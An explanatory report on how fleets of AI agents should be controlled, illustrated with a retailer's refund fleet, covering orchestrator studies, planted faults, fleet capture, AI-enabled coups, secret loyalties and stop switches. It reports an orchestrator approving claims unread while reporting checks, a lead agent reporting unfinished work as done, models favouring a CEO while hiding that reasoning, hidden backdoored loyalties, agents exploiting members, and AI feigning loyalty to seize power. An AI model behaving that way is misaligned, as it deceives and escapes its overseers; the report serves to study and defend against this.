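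Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. In all three model families, centralized teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers beat those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the scores were 42% and 37%. This is surprising because Zhu and colleagues blamed orchestrators for most failures. In a document-search system where the orchestrator often couldn't reconcile conflicting reports, they blamed it for 79% of failures. Both results can hold if an orchestrator makes many of the mistakes but needs capable workers to get anything right.

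Mixing models did not generally help. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, while distributed mixed teams scored 2 points above. The study's figures for Anthropic's models conflict. It describes the mixed team's 42% as a 31% improvement on the team that used only the stronger model, which one chart puts at 32%, but its table of mixed teams implies that the stronger-model team scored 43%, a point above the mixed team. A team with a Google orchestrator and OpenAI workers scored lowest, at 17%. Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared mistakes, but the retailer would need to test whether those models work well together.

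Most teams in the study had three workers, and none had more than nine agents. With the weaker of two Google models, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger one, the distributed design peaked earlier and the centralized design gained little beyond five agents. The number of turns grew roughly as 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. This formula doesn't apply to fleets of 1,000 agents, for which it gives about 400,000 turns per task. In a refund fleet of that size, for example, the agents don't all discuss the same claim.

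The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and its rule for choosing a design worked less well on slightly newer ones. The rule picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases from the original tests. For three later models, it predicted that a hybrid would do best at web research, with a score of 56%. The hybrids scored between 39% and 44%, and for each model a centralized or distributed team did better.

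### A second comparison, with forecasts

Independent agents did badly in the scaling study partly because nothing combined their answers sensibly. They do better when a program averages their answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats the rules about who communicates, who decides and how answers combine as a separate layer of a system, which researchers can change while keeping the model, tools and basic prompts the same.

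The study tested five designs on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the events were all decided after the model's training data ended. Agents could see the market's price history but could not search the web.

| Design | How it makes a forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyzes and the last forecasts | 0.153 | $0.36 |
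| Independent | A program averages three forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents criticize one another and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree or run out of rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

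Brier = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every design. Calibration error is high when, for example, events that the agents call 80% likely happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that an orchestrator would improve calibration by checking the final answer. The orchestrator's calibration error was 0.025, worse than the independent agents' 0.020, and its resolution was almost the same (0.112 versus 0.110). Forced consensus had the lowest resolution, 0.094, as the researchers expected. For example, Renate Reinsve received a Best Actress nomination, which the agents that had to agree had given a probability of 35%, while the other four designs had given it between 83% and 87%.

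None of the differences between designs is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the 94 questions that every design completed, the orchestrator and the independent agents differed by only 0.0002, which would take more than a million questions to confirm. The orchestrator did no better even though it had the advantage of using about three times as many tokens.

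However, the controller in this test had little information to check against. Without web access, the agents had hardly any information that the market price didn't already reflect, and no design beat the market price's score of 0.152. An orchestrator that can look up a parcel's tracking record has much more to check against.

### Faults planted on purpose

Average scores don't show where a mistake started or how far it spread, so some researchers introduce faults and track them. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in six systems of two to five agents, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages before other agents read them. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, by 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talked to one another, and by 5.5%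 in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent saw several versions of the answer. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, so their advantage over flat teams is uncertain.

In the hierarchies, Huang and colleagues corrupted only workers, never the judge. In two of the other systems, they compared a fault in the agent that gave instructions with a fault in the agent that followed them. On programming problems, the first system scored 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty follower, and the second scored 22.0% and 26.8%. An agent near the top can apparently correct mistakes from below, but its own mistakes do more damage because a worker that follows instructions has little basis for rejecting them. That reason still applies, although the models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date.

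Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to repair a three-agent programming chain. Both can work, but neither was consistently better. The chain solved 76.2% of the problems without faults and 43.3% with a faulty agent. Letting the agents challenge one another's work raised the faulty chain's score to 70.7%, adding a separate inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 74.4%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%. When the faults were in the messages instead, mutual challenges worked better than the inspector (72.0% versus 67.7%).

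A later experiment, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared a chain, a hierarchy and a flat design in 15,882 runs where messages between agents were lost, delayed or altered. The flat design was the same chain with a second route that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision, rather than a team of equals. It succeeded in 53.0% of runs, against 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

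Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff that this second route bypassed. When a fault occurred earlier, the flat design's advantage was less than one percentage point. The hierarchy failed because its supervisor had only one source of evidence, so the result is weak evidence about supervisors in general. Switching the system to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%.

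Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. In 76.2% of the failures they caused, the system had carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. Fetching the evidence again solved the problem in all 18 runs of one test, but in none when the same fault also affected the second delivery. An orchestrator that reads only "receipt valid" is in a similar position to that checking agent. It needs to open the receipt itself, preferably from the original file rather than the worker's copy.

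Repeating the work does not replace new evidence. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in chains of calculations that Claude models carried out. When a tool failed visibly, the agent did the calculation by hand and always recovered. It almost never recovered from hidden faults, such as a wrong number in its context, and retrying only repeated the mistake. An early hidden fault corrupted an average of 0.9 later steps in a three-step chain and 4.7 in a seven-step chain. This increase was partly built into the test, since each step used the previous result.

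A system with a central check can detect a problem and still fail to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress. The ledger flags loops, so the system detected a problem in 41% of these runs, but it did not respond effectively. In 90% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the mistake but didn't use it. Because all these runs failed, they can't show how often the orchestrator caught and solved a problem.

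Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to testing what happens when a wrong rule reaches every agent. They gave false information either to one agent or, through the shared task description, to all of them. Across six designs, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it and by 16 to 27 points when all did. Even the most accurate of their three models lost between 21 and 33 points. When every agent was misled, the agents could no longer correct one another's mistake.

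Yu and colleagues also found that the best place for a correction isn't always the end of the process. They measured how much of an error each agent passes on and combined these measurements along the links between agents. The combined figures predicted which arrangements errors would harm most with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the links. In another test, they disabled some agents' instructions, which cut accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent their method selected brought accuracy back to 31%.

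### The average round and the worst round

Each task in these experiments had its own team, so an orchestrator's mistake affected only that task. In the refund fleet, one orchestrator's rule affects 1,000 decisions. None of the studies measured how often an orchestrator issues a wrong rule to a whole fleet, so the retailer would have to estimate this from its own records.

Without a check, the agents make an average of 20 wrong decisions per round. Suppose a controller catches 80% of them, which leaves four, but in 0.5% of rounds it issues a wrong rule that makes all 1,000 decisions wrong. The average is then

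0.995 × 4 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 8.98.

The controller cuts the average by more than half, even though a wrong rule spoils one round in 200. Those rounds account for five of the nine errors in that average, so halving the number of wrong rules would lower it to 6.5, while halving the number of mistakes the controller misses would lower it to 7.0.

For a controller that catches a share c of mistakes, in a fleet whose agents are wrong with probability p, the average improves as long as the chance of a wrong rule stays below

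pc / [1 − p(1 − c)].

Here the limit is 1.6%, or about one round in 62. It doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, but it falls as the agents become more accurate, so better agents need a more reliable controller. If the agents were wrong only 0.2% of the time, the limit would be 0.16%, and a controller that issued a wrong rule in 0.5% of rounds would do more harm than good.

A retailer should decide by the average when losses simply add up and it can afford the worst round. If each wrong decision costs $40, the unchecked fleet loses about $800,000 over 1,000 rounds. The controlled fleet loses about $359,000, including roughly five rounds that cost $40,000 each. A retailer that can easily pay $40,000 should choose the controller.

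The worst round matters more when a large loss does damage that many small savings can't repair. For example, if the account that pays refunds holds only $25,000, a large loss could empty it, and honest customers' payments would start to fail. Or if the retailer's staff can correct 50 decisions per round, they could keep up with 20 scattered errors, but 1,000 at once would take them 20 rounds. The chance of at least one round with 1,000 errors is 39% in 100 rounds, 63% in 200 and 99% in 1,000.

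Removing the controller doesn't remove this risk. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, an unchecked fleet could still get all 1,000 decisions wrong in one round out of 500. A controller that runs on the same model as the agents might well miss such a round, and it would also add wrong rules of its own.

The retailer can also keep the check and limit how far a wrong rule reaches. It can try each new rule on 50 claims before applying it to the rest, or divide the fleet among 20 controllers that each make rules for 50 agents. The table assumes that the trial detects nine out of ten wrong rules and that the 20 controllers make their mistakes independently.

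| Arrangement | Average errors per round | How often a wrong rule affects any claims | How often all 1,000 decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 9.0 | 1 round in 200 | 1 round in 200 |
| One controller, with a trial on 50 claims | 4.7 | 1 round in 200 | 1 round in 2,000 |
| 20 separate controllers | 9.0 | About 1 round in 10 | Practically never |

Dividing control among 20 controllers leaves the average loss unchanged, because wrong rules are 20 times as common but each does a twentieth of the damage. It replaces a rare disaster with frequent losses of about 50 decisions, which the staff can correct before the next round. But this works only if the controllers fail independently, which they may not if all 20 run on the same model.

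## Who can capture a fleet, and what it takes

A wrong rule can reach 1,000 refund agents by accident or because someone planted it. Someone who captures the fleet picks the rule that benefits them most and tries to hide it from the retailer, so the damage can last much longer than it would from an honest mistake. Dividing control among several centers makes capture harder for some captors but barely harder for others.

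| Captor | What they need | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Access to the controller, or to something many agents share | A thief adds a rule that always pays certain accounts |
| Owner or insider | Authority that the agents already obey | A manager orders the agents to reject valid claims |
| The controlling agent | Aims that differ from its owner's, and little supervision | An orchestrator approves claims unread and reports that it checked them |
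| Anyone with influence over the rule makers | Money, jobs or information to offer | A large supplier obtains a safety standard that only its own agents meet |

### Outsiders

Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance each year of capturing the fleet's only controller. The retailer could instead set up five control centers, each with its own orchestrator, staff and 1% chance of capture. As with wrong rules, dividing the fleet equally among the centers changes the size of the losses but not the expected loss, which is still 1% of the fleet per year. Over ten years, an outsider has a 9.6% chance of capturing the single controller and all 1,000 agents with it. With five centers, the retailer has a 40% chance of losing at least one in ten years, but the chance of losing all five in any given year is one in ten billion.

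Five centers are better than one if the retailer can cope with losing 200 agents for a while, but worse if 200 agents can do as much harm as 1,000. A thief who needs only 200 agents to empty the refund account has a 4.9% chance of succeeding each year with five centers, compared with 1% with one center.

The five centers could also run the whole fleet jointly, so that a new rule takes effect only if at least three approve it. An outsider would then have to capture at least three centers. There are ten ways to choose three centers out of five, so the chance of this happening is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

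| Centers that must approve a rule | Yearly chance that a captor can impose rules | Yearly chance that a captor can block all rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

If all five centers must agree, anyone who captures one can block every change, including the one that would undo the damage.

These figures assume that capturing one center doesn't make it easier to capture the next. If all five run the same software, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that an outsider finds a flaw that opens all of them, the chance of capture goes back up to about 1 in 200. As in the beta-factor model, the shared flaw then accounts for nearly all of the risk. The shared weakness could be in the AI model, but it could also be a common login system or an administrator who works for all five centers.

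Small centers may also be easier to break into than one well-guarded controller. If each had a 2% chance of capture, the expected loss from splitting the fleet would double. With a rule that three must agree, the chance of losing control of the fleet would still be only about 1 in 13,000, as long as the captures were independent.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country, describes the shared-flaw problem in armies. If one AI project designs most of a military's autonomous weapons and reuses the same software, a few vulnerabilities may be enough to compromise most of them. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, but adds that this fails if the suppliers all build their products with AI from the same project, because that project could compromise every product.

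### Insiders and AI-enabled coups

An owner or manager can capture a fleet without breaking in, because the agents already follow their orders. In an ordinary company, they need other people to carry those orders out. Suppose a manager tells 1,000 clerks to reject valid claims, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance of reporting the order. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000. If the clerks are replaced by 1,000 copies of one model that also has a 1% chance of reporting it, and the copies all react alike, the chance that none does is 99%. Real clerks don't decide independently, since they may all fear for their jobs, and copies don't always react alike. Even so, replacing people with copies removes most of the chances for someone to object.

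Forethought applies this reasoning to governments. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could replace those people, so a leader might no longer need human supporters for a coup. Forethought sees three ways this could become possible:

- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for orders that break the law.
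- AI systems could be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached systems that the army buys.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan, to spread propaganda, to hack into military systems or to build weapons in secret.

These can reinforce one another. For example, a leader with sole access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that outside auditors lack the skill to find. Forethought made this argument in April 2025 and said it depended on AI far more capable than the models available then.

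The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. History supports the idea that coups depend on people's cooperation, but people often cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought thinks coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. An army of robots would need some substitute for that loyalty.

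It is less clear whether AI systems would obey a leader who broke the law. Forethought doesn't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, because developers will be under pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms. It worries more about ambiguous cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether models show a much weaker form of loyalty, favoring the person they report to without being told to. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. They could see that the CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to reach this target, and in others it would fall $30,000 short unless it cut spending. The instructions told every model to be objective and differed only in whether the model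 reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the CEO recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 3.5% for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. The models showed no such effect for a purchase that would not change operating income. The 3.8-point difference between the CEO and the auditor is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.065, one-sided), and three of the eight models showed no significant increase even when they reported to the CEO. A follow-up experiment with four models, all reporting to the CEO, gives clearer support. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the CEO and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

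The models in this study are mostly old, and slightly favoring the boss is very different from obeying an illegal order. But a manager can benefit from this bias without asking for it, so there is no order for an auditor to find. In one trial, a model's reasoning included the points that the cut would earn the CEO the bonus and that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. Neither point appeared in the explanation it sent to the CEO.

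There is some direct evidence that a widely used model can favor one person without telling its users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. The case also shows that outsiders can notice such behavior.

Deliberate loyalties may be harder to find. The same agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favor someone under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from ordinary ones, and asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty. These loyalties were narrow, however. Forethought's scenario requires a model that judges for itself when and how to help whoever it secretly serves, and nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce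 one. The agenda advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the company that made the model.

The idea that a few people will have sole access to the best AI is a forecast. Forethought expects rising costs, AI that speeds up its own development, and government centralization to reduce the number of leading projects. If several projects remain close in capability, their systems can monitor each other, and a hidden loyalty in one system would do less damage. Forethought thinks the risk would still be serious, because executives or officials could misuse their positions even if their project had rivals.

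Forethought considers a single national project particularly dangerous because no one outside it would have the expertise to check it, and any hidden loyalty or vulnerability would reach every system the government uses. But such a project could also reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Centralizing AI development to protect it from outsiders may therefore make it easier for people inside the project to take control.

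Forethought suggests two ways to divide command of military AI, which correspond to the two ways of using five control centers. Separate groups of weapons could report to separate officers, or a large group could act only on orders that several people have approved. Separate commands might not be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If five officers each commanded a fifth of the weapons, any one of them could be a threat. Joint approval avoids this problem, but only if a leader can't replace the people who refuse.

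A determined leader might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist, and that many potential coup leaders are probably opportunists who would not attempt a coup unless it looked easy. This reply is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the rest of the argument. The argument applies most directly to today's fleets where it concerns the loss of employees who might refuse or report an order. A retailer that automates its refund department loses those employees whether or not AI ever becomes capable enough for a coup.

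### When the controlling agent is the captor

Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it. Forethought points out that a leader might carry out a coup with AI that only pretends to share the leader's goals and later takes power for itself, in which case the controlling agent would have captured the fleet. Ordinary failures can look similar on a small scale. For example, Cursor's overloaded lead agent reported unfinished work as done, though this looks more like confusion than deliberate deception.

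Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, studied a controller's temptation to exploit those it controls. In their game, agents can work alone or join a group under a "center", which shares costs but gives the center power over its members. Suppose 30 shops each need a refund system that costs $1,000 a month to run. (The amounts are those in the paper, converted to dollars.) In a group of m shops, one shop is the center and runs a shared system, and all members split the $1,000 equally. Every shop except the center also loses $600 a month because it no longer controls its own refunds. Joining is worthwhile if

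1,000/m + 600 ≤ 1,000,

which means m has to be at least 2.5. The smallest worthwhile group therefore has three shops.

The center can also exploit a member and take $400 a month from it, for example through hidden fees. Members sign up for five months at a time and can't leave early. After each month there is a 1% chance that the whole arrangement ends, so later months count slightly less. Exploiting one shop for a full contract therefore earns the center an average of

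400 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ $1,960.

The exploited shop then leaves, which raises the center's share of the monthly cost from $1,000/m to $1,000/(m − 1), an increase of $1,000/[m(m − 1)]. Weighting each later month's increase by the chance that the arrangement lasts that long gives a total loss of about $95,100/[m(m − 1)]. Exploitation doesn't pay if this loss is at least $1,960, which requires m(m − 1) ≤ 48.5. Since m(m − 1) is 42 with seven shops and 56 with eight, seven shops is the largest group that meets this condition.

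| Shops in the group | Monthly cost to a member | Center's gain from exploiting one shop | Center's loss when that shop leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,100 | $1,960 | $47,550 |
| 3 | $933 | $1,960 | $15,850 |
| 7 | $743 | $1,960 | $2,264 |
| 8 | $725 | $1,960 | $1,698 |
| 30 | $633 | $1,960 | $109 |

Larger groups are cheaper for their members, but each member matters less to the center. A group is worthwhile if it has at least three shops and safe if it has at most seven, so 30 shops need between five and ten centers for every shop to join a group that is both.

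The upper limit depends heavily on how easily members can leave. If an exploited shop notices and leaves only half the time, the largest safe group shrinks from seven to five. If contracts last 20 months instead of five, it shrinks to three. A company that needs weeks of engineering to replace a model, as many in Marshall's survey did, is in effect on a longer contract.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, play the game in ten simulations of up to 20 contract periods each. Half of the simulations began with one agent in charge of all 30, and half with every agent on its own. Exploited members had to leave at the end of the period, but they often got a chance to rejoin later.

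| Result | One center at the start | No center at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55% | 62% |
| Rounds in which a member was exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centers' share of the gains from working together | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means the members would collectively have been better off alone. Several centers emerged in every simulation, but the groups didn't settle at the safe size. They grew to as many as 14 agents, broke up when exploited members left, and formed again. Agents spent only 25% to 29% of their time in groups of three to seven.

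The threat of leaving probably worked poorly because centers could replace the members they lost, whereas the calculation assumes that each loss is permanent. In the simulations, some centers said they expected to recover their membership after exploiting it.

GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than Luna, was more willing to exploit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed Sol 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a center, without revealing Luna's choices. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. Almost every agent of either kind was willing to become a center, so willingness to lead did not predict how a model would use its power. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly discussed the higher costs after members left when explaining its choices, while Sol mostly discussed how soon others would replace them.

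The two models made the same choice about exploitation in 65.7% of cases, compared with about 53% if their choices had been unrelated. Some of that agreement may come from cases where exploitation was clearly profitable. But the agreement means that giving different centers different models would not make their behavior fully independent.

Exploitation is a legal move in the game. The prompts label it "alternative treatment", state its payoff, and instruct each agent to maximize its own payoff. The simulations therefore show that these models will take a profitable opportunity that the rules allow, but not that an orchestrator would cheat its owner against instructions. Refund agents also can't leave their orchestrator, so the game fits a service that runs fleets for many companies better than it fits a single retailer's fleet. Such a service loses little when one customer leaves if another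 is waiting to sign up.

### Capturing the people who make the rules

A company can also gain power over fleets it doesn't run by influencing the rules for all of them, which economists call regulatory capture. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes two ways to do this: bribing officials and offering lenient ones well-paid jobs later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, notes that capture need not be corrupt. Regulated companies often shape rules in subtle ways that suit their business.

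*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Companies often promote their existing practices as best practices, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. For example, a supplier of refund agents might persuade a regulator to require a kind of activity log that only its own software produces. The rule would look like a safety measure and might be one, but it would also push retailers toward a single supplier, so a flaw in that supplier's agents could affect many retailers at once.

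Splitting a regulator's powers may help. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modeled regulators who pursue their own interests and can make deals with the company they oversee. In their model, dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators gives each less freedom to make deals that harm the public. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* tested this idea on a US reorganization that divided one maritime agency's work between two agencies. Investors treated the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as the theory predicts. This evidence is useful, but it covers only investors' expectations in one industry and doesn't show how the two agencies later behaved.

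The calculation for five control centers applies to regulators too. It is much harder for a company to win over three of five independent regulators than a single office. But the five share a flaw if they all depend on that company for information about how its agents work, or hope to work for it one day.

Having many authorities can also hide capture. Morrison, Adger and colleagues argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that research on overlapping authorities has paid too much attention to how they are arranged and too little to who has power within them. They distinguish the formal power to make rules from two less visible kinds. "Pragmatic power" is the freedom people have in carrying out rules, and "framing power" is the ability to shape how others see an issue.

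Their examples show how these less visible kinds of power can defeat good formal rules. The European Union set common goals for water quality, but local officials close to farming interests weakened the standards in individual river basins. The farming industry also portrayed the policy as interference by remote bureaucrats in Brussels. National, state and international protections overlapped at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, yet officials close to industry avoided enforcing some of them. Governments, local elites and foreign investors bypassed the safeguards for indigenous communities in a United Nations forest protection program. But the same gaps can also help weaker parties. Local nonprofit groups used the program's rules to win more secure land rights for indigenous people.

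A fleet's rules could fail in the same ways. A regulator might require audits of refund agents, but the staff who schedule the audits might choose only quiet weeks. A supplier might convince everyone that a 2% error rate is normal, so nobody asks whether the errors fall mostly on customers who are unlikely to complain. If there were several authorities, each could assume that another had checked.

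Morrison and colleagues suggest that loosely organized authorities may be best for familiar problems, where people agree on the solution and power is fairly equal. They think overlapping authorities may need a stronger center when the problem is new, there is less agreement, and power is very unequal. They pose this as a research question, not a finding. AI fleets seem closer to the second case, because a small local regulator would face suppliers with far more money and better knowledge of their own agents.

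## Stopping a fleet and answering for it

When someone takes over a fleet, or a wrong rule spreads through it, the owner has to stop the agents and then establish who is responsible. Having a single controller seems to make both jobs easier, though a company can centralize the power to stop agents without centralizing the power to assign their work, or the reverse.

### Twenty thousand actions in ten minutes

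Suppose each of the retailer's 1,000 agents takes an action every 30 seconds, such as opening a receipt or sending a payment. Together they take 2,000 actions a minute, so they take another 20,000 if stopping the fleet takes ten minutes. At ten actions per claim, they settle 2,000 claims in that time. If a faulty rule makes every decision wrong and each mistake costs $40, the delay costs $80,000.

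A faster stop command may not prevent many of the actions a fleet takes before it stops. Suppose a fleet takes 2,000 actions a minute. A monitor needs four minutes to detect the problem, an employee needs five to read the alert and decide, and the command takes one minute to reach the agents. An instant command would prevent only 2,000 of the 20,000 actions. Halving the time for detection and decision would prevent 9,000.

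Delaying the payments themselves could help even more. If refunds leave the account an hour after an agent approves them, the retailer can still cancel all 2,000. Reid and colleagues recommend such a delay for deals between different companies' agents. The delay makes honest customers wait an extra hour, and it doesn't help with actions that take effect at once, such as sending an email that reveals private data.

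The stop also has to reach every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that where agents can start other agents, shutting down an orchestrator may leave its subagents running unnoticed. Ten agents left running would take 20,000 actions in about 17 hours. An orchestrator should therefore pass a shutdown on to every agent it started, and the platform should cap how many agents can run at once.

Reid and colleagues also suggest giving agents a limited lifespan. Suppose each agent's access expires unless the retailer renews it every five minutes. If the retailer stops renewing access, the agents lose it over the next five minutes, even if no message can reach them. They take about 5,000 more actions in that time. But a broken renewal service would shut down a healthy fleet just as quickly.

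### One switch, many switches or automatic limits

The retailer could have one command that stops all 1,000 agents, a separate stop for each of 20 groups of 50, or limits that stop an agent automatically.

| | One stop command | A stop for each group | Automatic local limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds after someone decides | Seconds for one group, longer for all 20 | Immediate once an agent reaches the limit |
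| Working channel | Must reach every agent | Must reach every agent in the group | Not needed |
| A false stop | Halts 1,000 agents | Halts 50 agents | Usually halts one agent |
| Misuse | One person can halt the fleet or refuse to | Each person controls 50 agents | Whoever sets the limits can loosen them |

Group stops work best when the problem is confined to one group, because the other 950 agents can keep working. Group stops can be slow when the whole fleet is following a wrong rule. An employee who needs 15 seconds to stop each group would need five minutes to stop all 20, and the agents would take 5,250 actions in the meantime.

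Automatic limits are the fastest way to stop agents, but they can miss harm spread in small amounts across many agents. Suppose each agent settles two claims every ten minutes and normally approves half of its claims. A faulty rule that approves everything would make each agent pay two refunds instead of an average of one. But a healthy agent also approves both claims a quarter of the time, so a limit strict enough to catch the faulty rule would stop about 250 healthy agents every ten minutes in a fleet of 1,000.

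The error is much easier to see in the fleet's total. If the claims are unrelated, the fleet would almost never pay more than 1,100 refunds in ten minutes, but the wrong rule would push the total to 2,000. Detecting this requires a central count but not a central controller. The payment tool could keep the count and refuse further payments above a set total, which would stop the losses even if no agent received a command. This would also work in a distributed fleet, as long as all its payments go through one tool.

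A stop that runs through the orchestrator may fail when the orchestrator does, which is why chemical plants keep safety systems separate from control systems. An attacker might also seize the stop switch, either to hold the business hostage or to keep a captured fleet running. The retailer could let any one of five officers stop the fleet and any three restart it. One compromised officer could then neither prevent a stop nor keep the fleet down for long.

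### When a fleet waits for people

Some companies have agents ask a person for confirmation before a risky step. This can prevent individual mistakes, but a shared problem can make hundreds of agents ask at once. Waymo's driverless taxis sent a surge of such requests on December 20, 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis are not language-model agents, but they ask for confirmation in a similar way.

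Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks a remote worker for confirmation and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo had introduced these requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

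Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic lights went out around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The count includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary reasons, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for confirmation. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, but said it could not speak for their experience of the outage.

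Remote workers can serve many cars if requests arrive at different times. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 workers were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A blackout can cause many cars to send requests at once, so staffing that suits an average hour can be inadequate when confirmation is most important.

The refund fleet could build up a backlog just as easily. Suppose 1% of its 2,000 actions a minute need confirmation, and 12 reviewers can each handle two requests a minute. They receive 20 requests a minute and can answer 24. If a new kind of receipt raises the share to 3%, they receive 60. After ten minutes, 360 requests are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer.

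Confirmation also depends on a working connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that poor connectivity kept some of the cars stationary for much longer, a cause that Waymo doesn't mention in its accounts.

Waymo's remedies depend on a central view of the fleet, because a single car cannot tell from one dark light that a third of the city has lost power. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It could also suspend the whole service with one decision, though it made that decision almost an hour after the surge began. The refund fleet would take 110,000 actions during a 55-minute delay.

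Even then, Waymo had to tell the cars to pull over and park, because it could not just stop them where they were. It returned them to its depots in waves. A refund agent can usually stop between two actions, but if it has sent a payment and not yet recorded it, it might pay again after a restart. An owner therefore has to decide in advance what each agent should do when it receives a stop command.

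Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. Two engineering professors who study autonomous vehicles, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, disagreed. Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that both want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, so that operators must show they can handle large failures. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a problem. Waymo's fixes address power cuts, which supports the professors' view that a test covering large failures in general would be useful.

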